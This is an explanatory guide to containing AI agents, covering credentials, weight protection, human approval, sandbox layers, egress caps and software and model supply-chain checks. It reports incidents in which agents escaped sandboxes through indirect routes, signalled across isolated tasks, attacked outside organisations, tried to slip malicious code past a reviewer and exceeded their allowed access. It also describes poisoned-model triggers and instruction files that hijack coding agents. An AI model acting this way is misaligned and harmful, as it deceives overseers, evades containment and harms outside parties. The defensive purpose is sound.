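| 1 hour | 3,600 |
| 1 day | 86,400 |
| 90 days | 7,776,000 |

At one action a second, a modest rate for software, a run could take 300 actions before its five-minute credential expires. A hundred runs could take 30,000.

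The table assumes that the holder of a credential cannot renew it. Long jobs need renewal, so OAuth offers a refresh token, a second credential that the holder exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token along with a five-minute access token can therefore keep access beyond those five minutes, until the refresh token expires or the operator cancels it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid allow refresh tokens to last longer than access tokens.

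A misbehaving agent doesn't have to steal credentials, because it is the genuine workload, running the expected code on the right machine. It passes attestation every time it asks for a credential, so the platform issues it a new one every five minutes. In an hour, it can take 3,600 actions with twelve of these credentials, just as it could with a single one-hour credential.

Short-lived credentials let the operator stop an agent sooner after deciding to act. An agent that takes *r* actions a second can take at most *r* × (*D* + *L*) actions, where *D* is the time until the operator blocks renewal and *L* is the life of one credential, both in seconds. Suppose an agent takes one action a second, the operator needs 20 minutes to notice the problem and block renewal, and the agent renewed its credential just before the block. It can take up to 1,500 actions with five-minute credentials and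 4,800 with one-hour credentials. In both cases, 1,200 of those actions happen before the block. Cutting the credential's life from five minutes to one would prevent at most another 240 actions, so once credentials last only five minutes, the operator gains more from noticing problems sooner.

Renewal therefore needs its own conditions. The simplest is a deadline for the whole run. If Maya's task should take two hours, the authorisation server issues nothing after that, however often the agent asks. The scheduler can also confirm before each renewal that the run is still active and has stayed within its limits. These checks must run outside the agent's sandbox.

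The authorisation server can tie a token to a private key on the machine that received it (proof of possession), so that a stolen copy fails on any other machine. This doesn't stop an agent on the original machine from misusing the token, because the key is there. For refresh tokens that programs use, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend monitoring for signs of compromise and accepting requests only from registered devices. For the most sensitive work, they suggest leaving out automatic renewal or issuing a token that works only once. For example, an agent with a single-use token to delete one named checkpoint can use it for only one deletion, however fast the agent works.

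### Stricter rules for the weights

Model weights need tighter rules because one successful copy is enough. At one action a second, a single second might do it.

In normal operation, only the training job and the serving system need the weights. An operator can therefore start by giving no one permanent access, and give a few trained staff temporary access when a task needs it, such as moving a checkpoint to new storage or investigating a damaged file. Limiting access to a few people also makes a leak easier to investigate.

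The operator stores the weights in encrypted form, and the decryption keys belong in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally without releasing them. The module unlocks the weights only after the serving system, on starting, proves through attestation that it is the approved program on an approved machine, so an engineer who copies the encrypted files cannot use them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require such modules for the signing keys of high-impact federal systems. The same reasoning applies to the keys that protect weights, because in both cases one stolen key can undo many other safeguards.

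The earlier rule that two people approve any operation on the weights works only if each approval is specific. If an engineer needs to move a checkpoint, the request should state the file, the destination and the time allowed, and the second person should see the command as well as the engineer's description of it. Both confirm by touching a hardware key, so that an agent on one of their laptops can't confirm for them. The system then issues a credential that covers only that transfer and expires when it ends.

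An administrator with standing rights to edit the access policy can get around the two-person rule by removing the second approver, copying the weights and then restoring the rule. The rule must therefore also cover changes to the policy, the hardware module and the approval software. The six agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for privileged actions, which exist only while somebody needs them. For example, an administrator who has to repair the storage system requests the rights and gets them for an hour.

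These rules slow people down, which can prolong an outage when the people who can approve a repair are unavailable. Operators usually keep an emergency account for such cases. Opening it should require two people, and any use should alert the security team immediately. Operators should replace its credential afterwards. Galluzzo and Regenscheid similarly recommend that two or more people take part whenever staff distribute cryptographic keys by hand, particularly valuable keys that stay in use for a long time.

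### Approval by a person or by policy

The six agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. The agencies accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but want a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. Agents built on the same model are a weak substitute for independent reviewers, since they may make the same mistakes.

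A person can notice that a request makes no sense, even if no rule forbids it. But when an agent asks too often, its user learns to click "allow" without reading, just to keep the work moving. NIST's post calls this consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack on sign-in systems, in which a thief with a stolen password sends the owner repeated approval requests until the owner accepts one.

The attack is good evidence that people sometimes approve requests they should refuse. It is weaker evidence about how they handle agents' requests, because the post gives no figures for how often people wrongly approve them or how quickly their attention fades. The number of reviewers needed is easier to estimate. If an agent takes one action a second and 1 percent of its actions need approval, it makes 36 requests an hour. If a careful review takes 30 seconds, a person who does nothing else can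 handle 120 requests an hour, enough to cover three agents. A platform with a thousand agents would need about 300 people on duty at any moment.

Automatic policy has no such limit. It applies the same rule to every request, however many there are, and answers quickly enough for an agent. But somebody must write the rule in advance, in terms a computer can check, such as "no payments above $500" rather than "no changes Maya would object to." A policy also controls only the services it covers. NIST's post warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may gain more access by exploiting vulnerabilities or finding abandoned credentials.

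Policy should therefore decide almost every request, refusing whatever it doesn't expressly allow, and people should review only requests for rare actions that are hard to reverse. Maya's agent can read the repository and propose changes without asking anyone, but it must ask once before a change goes live. Another way to reduce requests for approval is to have the person approve a plan at the start and let policy confine the agent to it. According to NIST's post, AI companies are working on such "flight plans".

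Operators can also check whether approvers are still paying attention by recording how long each decision takes and occasionally inserting a harmless test request that should be refused. If approvers spend two seconds on each request and approve the test requests, human review is no longer working, and the operator should reduce the number of requests or replace the approval step with a policy rule.

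Approval screens must never be used to collect passwords. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, allows requests to the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that these requests could also be used to collect the user's credentials, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol warns against using the feature for sensitive information. If a task needs more access, the user should grant it through the authorisation server, which limits the grant and sets an expiry date.

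## Isolating workloads and limiting what they can reach

Permissions restrict an agent only when it uses services that check them. The code that Maya's agent writes runs on a computer, and a flaw in that computer, or in something connected to it, can give that code access without a permission check. Operators therefore also limit what the code can reach.

Weak barriers are sufficient less often than they used to be. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox limit, whereas a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

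### Five layers around a run

Suppose Maya's agent writes a program and runs it in a sandbox, before anyone has read it, to see whether the failing test now passes. The model runs on other machines, sends commands to the sandbox and gets the output back, so the sandbox doesn't need to hold the model's weights.

The innermost layer is usually a container, which gives a program its own view of files, network and running processes, and limits its memory and processor time. This keeps one run from reading another's files or using up the machine's resources. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files and sends data for every program. The kernel accepts hundreds of kinds of request, and a flaw in how it handles any of them may let a program take over the kernel and every other container with it. A company might accept this risk for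 code that its engineers have reviewed, but the risk is hard to justify for code that nobody has read, written by a model that can try thousands of variations. On 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox.

A virtual machine gives each run its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine and imitates hardware such as a disk and a network card. A program that takes over its kernel still controls only its own virtual machine, and it needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the processor, to escape. Each run needs a separate virtual machine for this protection, because containers inside the same virtual machine share its kernel. Lightweight virtual machines leave out most of the imitated devices, so there is less code that could contain a flaw.

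The third layer is a separate cluster that the operator reserves for untrusted code, with its own machines, storage, accounts and administrators. An agent that escapes its virtual machine there can reach other test runs, but no model weights and no credentials that work elsewhere in the company.

A network firewall outside the cluster drops traffic to any address the operator has not permitted. It should run on separate equipment under separate administrators, so that an agent in control of the whole cluster still can't switch it off. Because it filters mainly by address, it can't distinguish between an agent reading a manual on a permitted site and one posting a message there.

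A gateway can detect the difference because it inspects each request and forwards it only if an allowlist permits both the destination and the action. The three agencies recommend a strict allowlist where possible, and a monitored gateway for whatever network access remains. Allowlist entries need to be narrow. An entry that permits an entire code-hosting site gives the agent access to millions of strangers' projects, so the entry for Maya's agent should name one repository and permit only reading.

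Using several layers helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. If agents get past each of two independent layers in 1 of 100 runs, they get past both in 1 of 10,000. If both layers take their rules from the same faulty settings file, the rate stays near 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 10,000, a platform that does 100,000 runs a month would have about ten escapes. Real layers are also never fully independent, because an agent skilled enough to beat one is more likely to beat the next.

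### Indirect routes

An agent can escape a sandbox indirectly, through a permitted service that has wider access than the sandbox does. OpenAI's agents got out this way in July, using a package server. If an agent can make such a service fetch an address the agent chooses, it can reach the internet even though every firewall rule works as written.

It helps to draw the platform as a set of points, with an arrow from A to B wherever A can make B do something. A sandbox is connected to the internet if any chain of arrows, however long, leads from it to the internet. The drawing also shows routes between sandboxes. If 1,000 sandboxes can all read and write one shared store, any of the 499,500 pairs can exchange messages through it. The operator can close these routes by giving each sandbox a private copy of the store and deleting the copies later.

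After the July incident, OpenAI cut its research environment's outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and the agents gained limited internet access through vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

An operator can find and close such routes in six steps:

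1. From inside a sandbox, list everything that answers. The diagram shows what engineers intended to connect, which may differ. Include name lookup (the service that turns a site's name into an address), clocks, logging, sign-in, storage and the cloud provider's management interface.
2. For each service on the list, write down what it can reach and what a request can make it do, such as fetch a page or save a file that others can read.
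3. Repeat for every newly listed service until nothing new turns up.
4. Mark each chain that ends at the internet, another sandbox, the weights or the platform's own controls.
5. Break each marked chain. The best way is to remove the service. Otherwise the operator can cut the service's own internet connection and load what it needs in advance, or give every run a private, read-only copy.
6. Where a connection has to stay, restrict it at two independent points, and repeat the exercise whenever somebody changes a service.

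For the fifth step, a data diode of the kind RAND proposes for its inference centres could let new packages in while its hardware prevents any data from leaving by the same link. Logs must go out, so they need a separate link with a volume limit and a fixed format that leaves little room for other data.

Isolated workloads can also communicate through hardware they share. OpenAI's red-team agents, which it had told to attack its defences, signalled to each other through a processor shared by two isolated tasks. In most of these communication tests, the researchers had pointed the agents towards possible channels or supplied the method, according to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli news report. The tests therefore show that such channels exist, but are weaker evidence that an agent in ordinary training would find one. An operator who wants to rule them out can give each high-risk run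 a whole machine, though this leaves much hardware idle.

### Environments that serve once

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that nothing an agent leaves behind can help or mislead the next one. For each run, the scheduler starts a new virtual machine from a signed template and copies in only the files the task needs. When the run ends, a separate program collects and checks the named results, such as the proposed code change. The scheduler then deletes the machine, its disk, its credentials and its private copies of any helper services. Engineers who want to study a failed run should work on a saved copy with no network access, because restarting the used machine would mean it was no longer single-use.

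An environment is single-use only if nothing it can write to outlasts it. A British test in July 2026 used virtual machines with open internet access. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

### Keeping the limits out of the workload's hands

A firewall cannot contain a workload that can edit the firewall's rules. This is a risk in cloud computing because engineers change the network by sending commands to a management service, and any program with the right credential can send the same commands.

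The operator should therefore give workloads no identity that the management service accepts, and block their route to that service. Helper services need the same restrictions, since an agent that takes one over inherits its rights. People should change the rules through a reviewed file, with a second person's approval, and a program outside the cluster should regularly compare the rules in force with the approved ones. If the gateway fails, traffic should stop. Engineers under pressure to restore a stalled training run are tempted to bypass the gateway, so a bypass should require the same two-person approval as a rule change.

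*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal research model tried to find another way onto the internet after its permitted connection failed.

### OpenAI's August plan and what happened to it

In August 2026 OpenAI published a plan for its research environments that uses most of these measures. High-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and across the cluster. Technical controls deny high-risk workloads any direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks. Other research workloads may also use that service, and may fetch live pages through it, but only case by case. Further controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own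 network boundaries. OpenAI said it aimed to leave few paths out, if any, even for an agent in control of an entire cluster.

OpenAI halted research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use internet-capable tools, and reviewed workloads one by one before letting them resume. In mid-August, a significant number were still waiting for their environments to be upgraded, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

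On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot through a limited path opened by a misconfigured name-lookup service. The agent had been looking for a blog post's author, and its search tool had returned nothing useful. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) called the upgrades made since July insufficient.

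OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days. It added two separate blocks, either of which it says would have prevented the access. It also had teams of its most capable hacking agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, and gave them source code and configuration details. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways out of virtual machines. OpenAI patched what they found, resumed training on 1 October and now reserves computing power to run such attacks continuously.

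OpenAI claims that its red-team agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit or one that monitors would detect, and in September detection did not stop the run. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have cautioned that they have not verified all the fixes.

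The September failure is a reason to keep the layered design but distrust any first attempt at building it. The plan already ruled out indirect internet access, but one overlooked service provided it. By November, OpenAI had concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

### Protecting weights while a model runs

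Encryption protects model weights in storage, but a processor has to decrypt them before using them. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights are then readable in memory, where an administrator or an intruder with the same rights can copy them.

Confidential computing closes this gap in the hardware. The main processor encrypts a protected program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even the operating system and the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. An AI processor may instead block outside access to its own memory and encrypt whatever passes in or out. A large model runs across many processors, so the links between them need the same protection.

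The decryption key goes out only after attestation, which takes four steps on a rented server:

1. As the server starts, its chips compute a fingerprint of each piece of firmware and software they load.
2. The chips sign the fingerprints with a key from the manufacturer.
3. A key server run by the weights' owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
4. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected program.

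An altered serving program has a different fingerprint, so it doesn't get the key to decrypt the model's weights. The model's owner can therefore run it on a rented server without trusting the cloud provider's staff, but must still trust the chip maker. A flaw in the approved program also defeats the scheme, because that program handles the decrypted weights.

### What a cap on outgoing data buys

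With a cap on egress, the time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

At the highest speed, a theft that starts after the staff go home finishes before midnight. At the lowest speed, a security team that checks traffic volume weekly could catch the theft before 8 percent of the file has been taken.

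A thief can shrink a model to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, with some loss of quality. This cuts the time needed to copy it out from 93 days to 23. The bandwidth cap has to apply to the total across all links, because ten links capped at one megabit per second each can carry ten together. The cap should also be enforced by equipment that nobody can reconfigure remotely, so that a thief can't raise it before copying the model.

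A text service can run under a tight bandwidth limit. A 500-word answer takes up about 3,000 bytes, so one megabit per second is enough for roughly 40 answers per second. A service that returns images or video needs far more bandwidth.

The bandwidth cap protects large files, but it doesn't protect other people's servers from an agent. A password or a command to a website is short enough to cross even the slowest link in the table in a few thousandths of a second, and the agent that reached the chatbot in September needed hardly any bandwidth. Only the allowlist limits whom an agent can contact.

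### Test machines that were online by mistake

These layers only help if someone has switched them on. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real organisations during security tests. According to an opinion piece in TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told in their instructions that they were in an offline simulation. Anthropic mainly blamed the test software and operational failures.

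The wrong instruction probably made things worse. A model that treats its environment as a simulation has less reason to leave a company's server alone, since the server might be part of the exercise. The TechRadar contributor writes that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had also broken into three outside companies in May.

A check before each run would probably have caught the mistake at Anthropic. Before the agent starts, a small program runs in the same environment with the same identity and network settings. It tries to contact an outside server that the operator controls, look up an external domain name and reach a neighbouring sandbox. The operator checks the outside server's log for the result, because a request can leave the sandbox even if no reply gets back. If anything arrives, the scheduler blocks the run.

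When two organisations share a test, both should see the result. They can also generate the firewall rules and the agent's instructions from one settings file, so that the agent is never told that a connected machine is offline.

Checking containment once at the start of a project isn't enough. OpenAI notes that gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The Vanguard USA reports that under the October guidance, operators confirm that allowlists and other containment layers work before they restart agents. The check takes a minute or two, so there is little reason to run it only before restarts.

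Such a check finds only the routes its author thought of. To find the others, the agencies want people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They would use AI systems for this only where the systems' out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. Running the attacks on an isolated copy of the platform can meet that condition.

### The British test with the internet on

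The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately left its machines connected to the internet and had the developers' filters against dangerous cyber work switched off. It wanted to measure what models could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, who can search the web and download tools.

The test compared two simulated computer networks, in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 runs in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations outside the test:

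| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Agents went out of bounds in about one run in twelve overall, and in about one in five with Mythos 5. These rates are a weak guide to other settings because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

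In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the volunteer reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI's general security monitoring noticed odd traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

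No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines protected AISI's other systems as intended, but the open internet connection exposed everyone else's. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind. Staff will have to justify internet access each time.

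On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation also reported that the developers' models had attacked outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### How much isolation research can bear

Isolation is expensive and slows research. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new standards had required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Isolation also limits what agents can learn in training. Companies sell agents that browse the web and use applications, and an agent that has never used a website in training will do these tasks badly.

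OpenAI's compromise is an "offline world", a large store of saved and indexed web pages that agents can search and browse without touching the real sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live internet access unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Anthropic has ended live access in all its internal tests, according to ynet. It did so after cases such as one in which its model Claude got an error while using a university's online tool for a scientific analysis, then exploited a weakness in the site to run the calculation on the university's server.

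Saved web pages can't accept an order or send a confirmation, so developers have to build imitation shops and mailboxes for such tasks. An imitation may behave differently from the real thing or be easy to recognise as fake. AISI still can't say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and this would be even harder to judge if everything around them were fake. Its test also revealed behaviour towards real people that AISI had never observed before, which a sealed test might have missed.

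But a live internet connection can also spoil a test. OpenAI's July evaluation was supposed to measure whether a model could work out an attack for itself, and an agent that finds the solution online gets a score that doesn't measure this. A sealed environment is better for that kind of test. A live connection is worth its risk only when the result depends on how real services respond. Even then, the operator can usually limit access to a few sites whose owners have agreed, and have someone watch the run who can stop it.

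According to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler objected to air-gapping whole data centres, which means physically disconnecting them from outside networks. He said research teams would then have to live near data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the expense. OpenAI keeps some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor the experiments. OpenAI's earlier post *reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced ai* calls "airgap" an underspecified term that plays down the compromises in systems that have to be connected.

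Adler's objection is strong for everyday research, where hundreds of people start and change experiments from their desks, but weaker for a short, dangerous test of an unreleased model, which a small team could run on site with a fixed set of software. The sandbox also needs far less connectivity than the cluster around it. An operator can block all of an agent's outside connections while staff keep theirs, provided that the agent cannot use the staff's connections. The vulnerabilities in OpenAI's logging and sign-in services show how hard that is to guarantee.

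## Checking the software, models and data that enter the platform

Even a sandbox with no outside connection runs code that outsiders wrote. Operators bring in software libraries, trained models, datasets and tools, and an attacker who has tampered with one of them doesn't need to get past the firewall. Operators must therefore check that each incoming file is the one its maker released and that it is safe to use. Established tools are much better at the first check than the second.

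### One software package, from source to production

Suppose Maya's agent wants to fix the failing test with a small open-source library that reads dates. Seven checks can stop a bad copy before it reaches production:

1. Source review. The library's maintainers read each change before they accept it.
2. Isolated build. A build server turns the source code into a package in a fresh environment that closes afterwards. It also produces provenance, a signed record of the package's origin and the build process.
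3. Signature. The maintainers or their build server sign the finished package.
4. Intake. The company's package server downloads one copy and checks the signature and provenance. It then holds the package for a few days while scanners look for malware.
5. Pinning. Maya's project names an exact version of the library and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If a single character changes, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails.
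6. Internal build. The company's own build server combines Maya's code and the library into a container image and signs it.
7. Admission. Before a production machine starts the image, the cluster checks the signature and refuses anything unsigned.

Pinning a package's hash is safer than pinning its version number, because whoever controls a package server can put a different file under the same number. OpenAI's agents tampered with a shared package cache. Pinned hashes also protect against this, as long as no agent can edit the list of hashes.

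SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification that grades the build. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Against mistakes and missing documentation |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
| L3 | The build platform is hardened | Against tampering during the build |

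At L1, an attacker can write false provenance. At L2, someone who swaps the package after the build can't produce a matching signed record. L3 also prevents builds from interfering with one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's scripts. But if the source code is malicious, an L3 build server will still produce a malicious package with accurate provenance. Version 1.2 of the specification restores the separate source code track that version 1.0 had dropped.

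Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to guard a private key for years, as traditional signatures require. The signer proves an identity, such as an email account or a build server's workload identity, and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. A public log records each signature, so maintainers can spot one they didn't make. Anyone can get a Sigstore signature, so the person checking a file has to specify whose signature to expect.

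Mistakes in identifying the publisher can undermine these checks. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, offers Trusted Publishing, which lets a project's build system upload packages without a stored password. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that a flaw involving slugs, the short names in web addresses, exposed more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads.

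A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components with their versions and suppliers. If the date library has a malicious release, the operator can search the stored SBOMs and quickly find the images that contain it, including those that got it through another library. An SBOM may be incomplete, and it doesn't block bad components. A bill of materials for a model can list the base model, the datasets and the training code.

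### One model, from download to serving

A model usually arrives as a folder with weights, settings and sometimes scripts. Suppose Maya's company wants a freely downloadable model to sort bug reports. An engineer finds the publisher's account through the developer's own website and copies one exact revision into quarantine. She verifies the signature, removes scripts the company doesn't need and scans the rest. She first loads the model in a sandbox with no network access or credentials. After testing it, the company signs the folder with its own key, and its serving cluster loads only models signed with that key.

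The sandbox is necessary because some weight files can run code as they load. The best-known of these formats is pickle, which Python programmers use to save almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and the loading program carries them out. Those instructions can call functions that start other programs, so a malicious file can take over a machine before anyone uses the model. Scanners look for calls that a model file shouldn't need, but attackers can disguise these calls.

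Safetensors, a safer format, stores the numbers and a short header with the name, shape and position of each block. The loader copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Converting a pickle file still requires opening it once, so that step should also run in a sandbox. Safetensors doesn't protect against scripts in the same folder or bugs in the loading program, and it doesn't change how the model behaves.

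*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any format and size. It hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the full list of hashes, so verification fails if someone changes the settings, even if the weights are unchanged. The signer can use Sigstore or the company's own keys. OpenSSF notes that different teams generally train and deploy a foundation model, so the signature lets the deploying team confirm that it received what the training team released.

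Google (2023) proposed using SLSA for models too, treating training as a kind of build. The provenance would record the data, the code and any base model. With ordinary software, a sceptic can often check the provenance by rebuilding the package from source and comparing the results. Few people can afford to repeat a large training run, and the new weights would probably differ slightly anyway.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is free of planted behaviour. Someone could slip doctored examples into a coding model's training data so that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain string. If the developer doesn't notice and signs the finished model, the signature will be valid and the hashes will match. A malware scan will find nothing, because the file contains no malware. Testing may miss the behaviour too. A trigger of eight lower-case letters could be any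 of about 209 billion strings, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than six years.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one somebody approved | Whether that file was safe |
| Valid signature | The holder of a named identity or key signed this exact file | Whether the signer was honest, careful or hacked |
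| SLSA L3 provenance | Which build platform made the file, and from which inputs | Whether the inputs were safe |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier lists as components | Whether the list is complete and the components are sound |
| Clean malware scan | The scanner found no pattern it recognises | New or disguised malware, and planted behaviour |
| Safetensors format | Reading the weights doesn't execute code from the file | Other files in the folder, and planted behaviour |

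An operator can reduce the remaining risk by asking how the developer worked. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as SP 800-218A, adds AI-specific recommendations to SP 800-218, NIST's general framework for secure software development. It covers obtaining data, training and evaluating the model, and building the model into other software. NIST intends it for buyers as well as developers, and a buyer could use it to write questions for a supplier, such as who can change the training data and how the supplier would notice a change. Following the recommendations gives a supplier a sound process but doesn't certify any particular model.

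### Datasets, container images and tools for agents

Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the pages can change after the list is published. The operator should download the data once, hash it and train only from that copy. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk, describes extending OpenSSF's model signing to datasets and related files. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the data was already bad when it was downloaded, so staff still have to inspect samples and anything odd, such as thousands of near-identical documents from one new site.

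Container images have a similar weakness, because engineers often request them by a label such as "latest", which the publisher can move to a different image at any time. The admission rule should accept only images requested by hash.

Plug-ins for coding agents deserve at least as much suspicion as libraries, since they often run with all of a developer's permissions. A tool server, which offers an agent functions such as searching a database, is harder to check. If another company runs it, the operator can't hash the code, and that company can change the code after the operator approves it. The model also reads the server's descriptions of its tools, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. An operator can run its own copy of the server where possible, save the approved descriptions and block any tool whose description changes.

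Even plain text files need checking. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a case, published by the security company Forever Security on 22 October 2026, in which an instruction file in a Downloads folder was written to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install a malicious package. Some settings files run commands as soon as a developer opens the folder containing them. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that a worm called Miasma used seven such files, for tools including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Operators should review these files as they would code, and open unfamiliar projects in a sandbox.

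### Three attacks from 2026

On 7 May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords and other credentials. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository became the site's top trending entry, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, so there were probably far fewer victims than downloads. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fitted two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found six other repositories that another account had uploaded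 on 24 April with a nearly identical script.

A pinned hash would not have helped here, because users received exactly the file the attackers had published. Either requiring OpenAI's signature or forbidding scripts in a model folder from running outside a sandbox would have stopped the attack.

On 8 October, attackers published a malicious version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs agents' code in isolated environments. Researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 every 11 minutes. The malware ran during installation, on developers' machines and build servers, so Tensorlake's sandboxes gave no protection. It looked for credentials and tried to spread through the victim's packages. In some circumstances, the malware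 could wipe a victim's home directory if they revoked a stolen GitHub token, which is a good reason to isolate the machine before revoking the token.

Three weeks later, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Cursor put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to set up lasting remote access and sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like credentials. Cursor said it had no evidence of tampering with the official distribution and that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version.

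Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided the Tensorlake package and the extension. A day would probably have been too short for the six earlier model repositories, which went up 13 days before HiddenLayer's discovery. If everyone waited, attacks would still be discovered, because security companies scan new releases without waiting for victims to report a problem.

Security tools need these checks as well. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* describes attacks by a group called TeamPCP on Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a gateway to language models. In both cases, the attackers used stolen credentials within hours. An intake scanner should therefore run in a sandbox too, with no credentials that work elsewhere.

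### When agents install, write and publish code

An agent can install dozens of packages during one task without first looking at each library's page, as a human developer might. It may also make up a plausible library name, and if an attacker has registered that name, the agent installs the attacker's code. Agents should therefore install only from the company's package server, which serves only packages that have passed intake. An agent that needs a new package can request it and work on something else in the meantime.

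Agents also write code that ends up in production, sometimes including the code that is supposed to restrain them. Several rules keep a mistaken or misbehaving agent from changing the platform on its own:

- An agent never approves or merges its own change, and approval from another copy of the same model doesn't count.
- The person who gave the agent the task counts as an author, so somebody else must approve. Otherwise one employee with an agent could get around the two-person rule.
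- Approval applies to one exact version. If the agent edits the code afterwards, it needs approval again.
- Changes to build instructions, lists of packages, required tests and admission rules go to the people responsible for them, separately from other work.
- The build system accepts only merged code and keeps its signing keys where neither agents nor build scripts can reach them.
- Every change carries the identity of the run that wrote it.

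The code repository must enforce these rules, and no agent may have permission to edit its settings.

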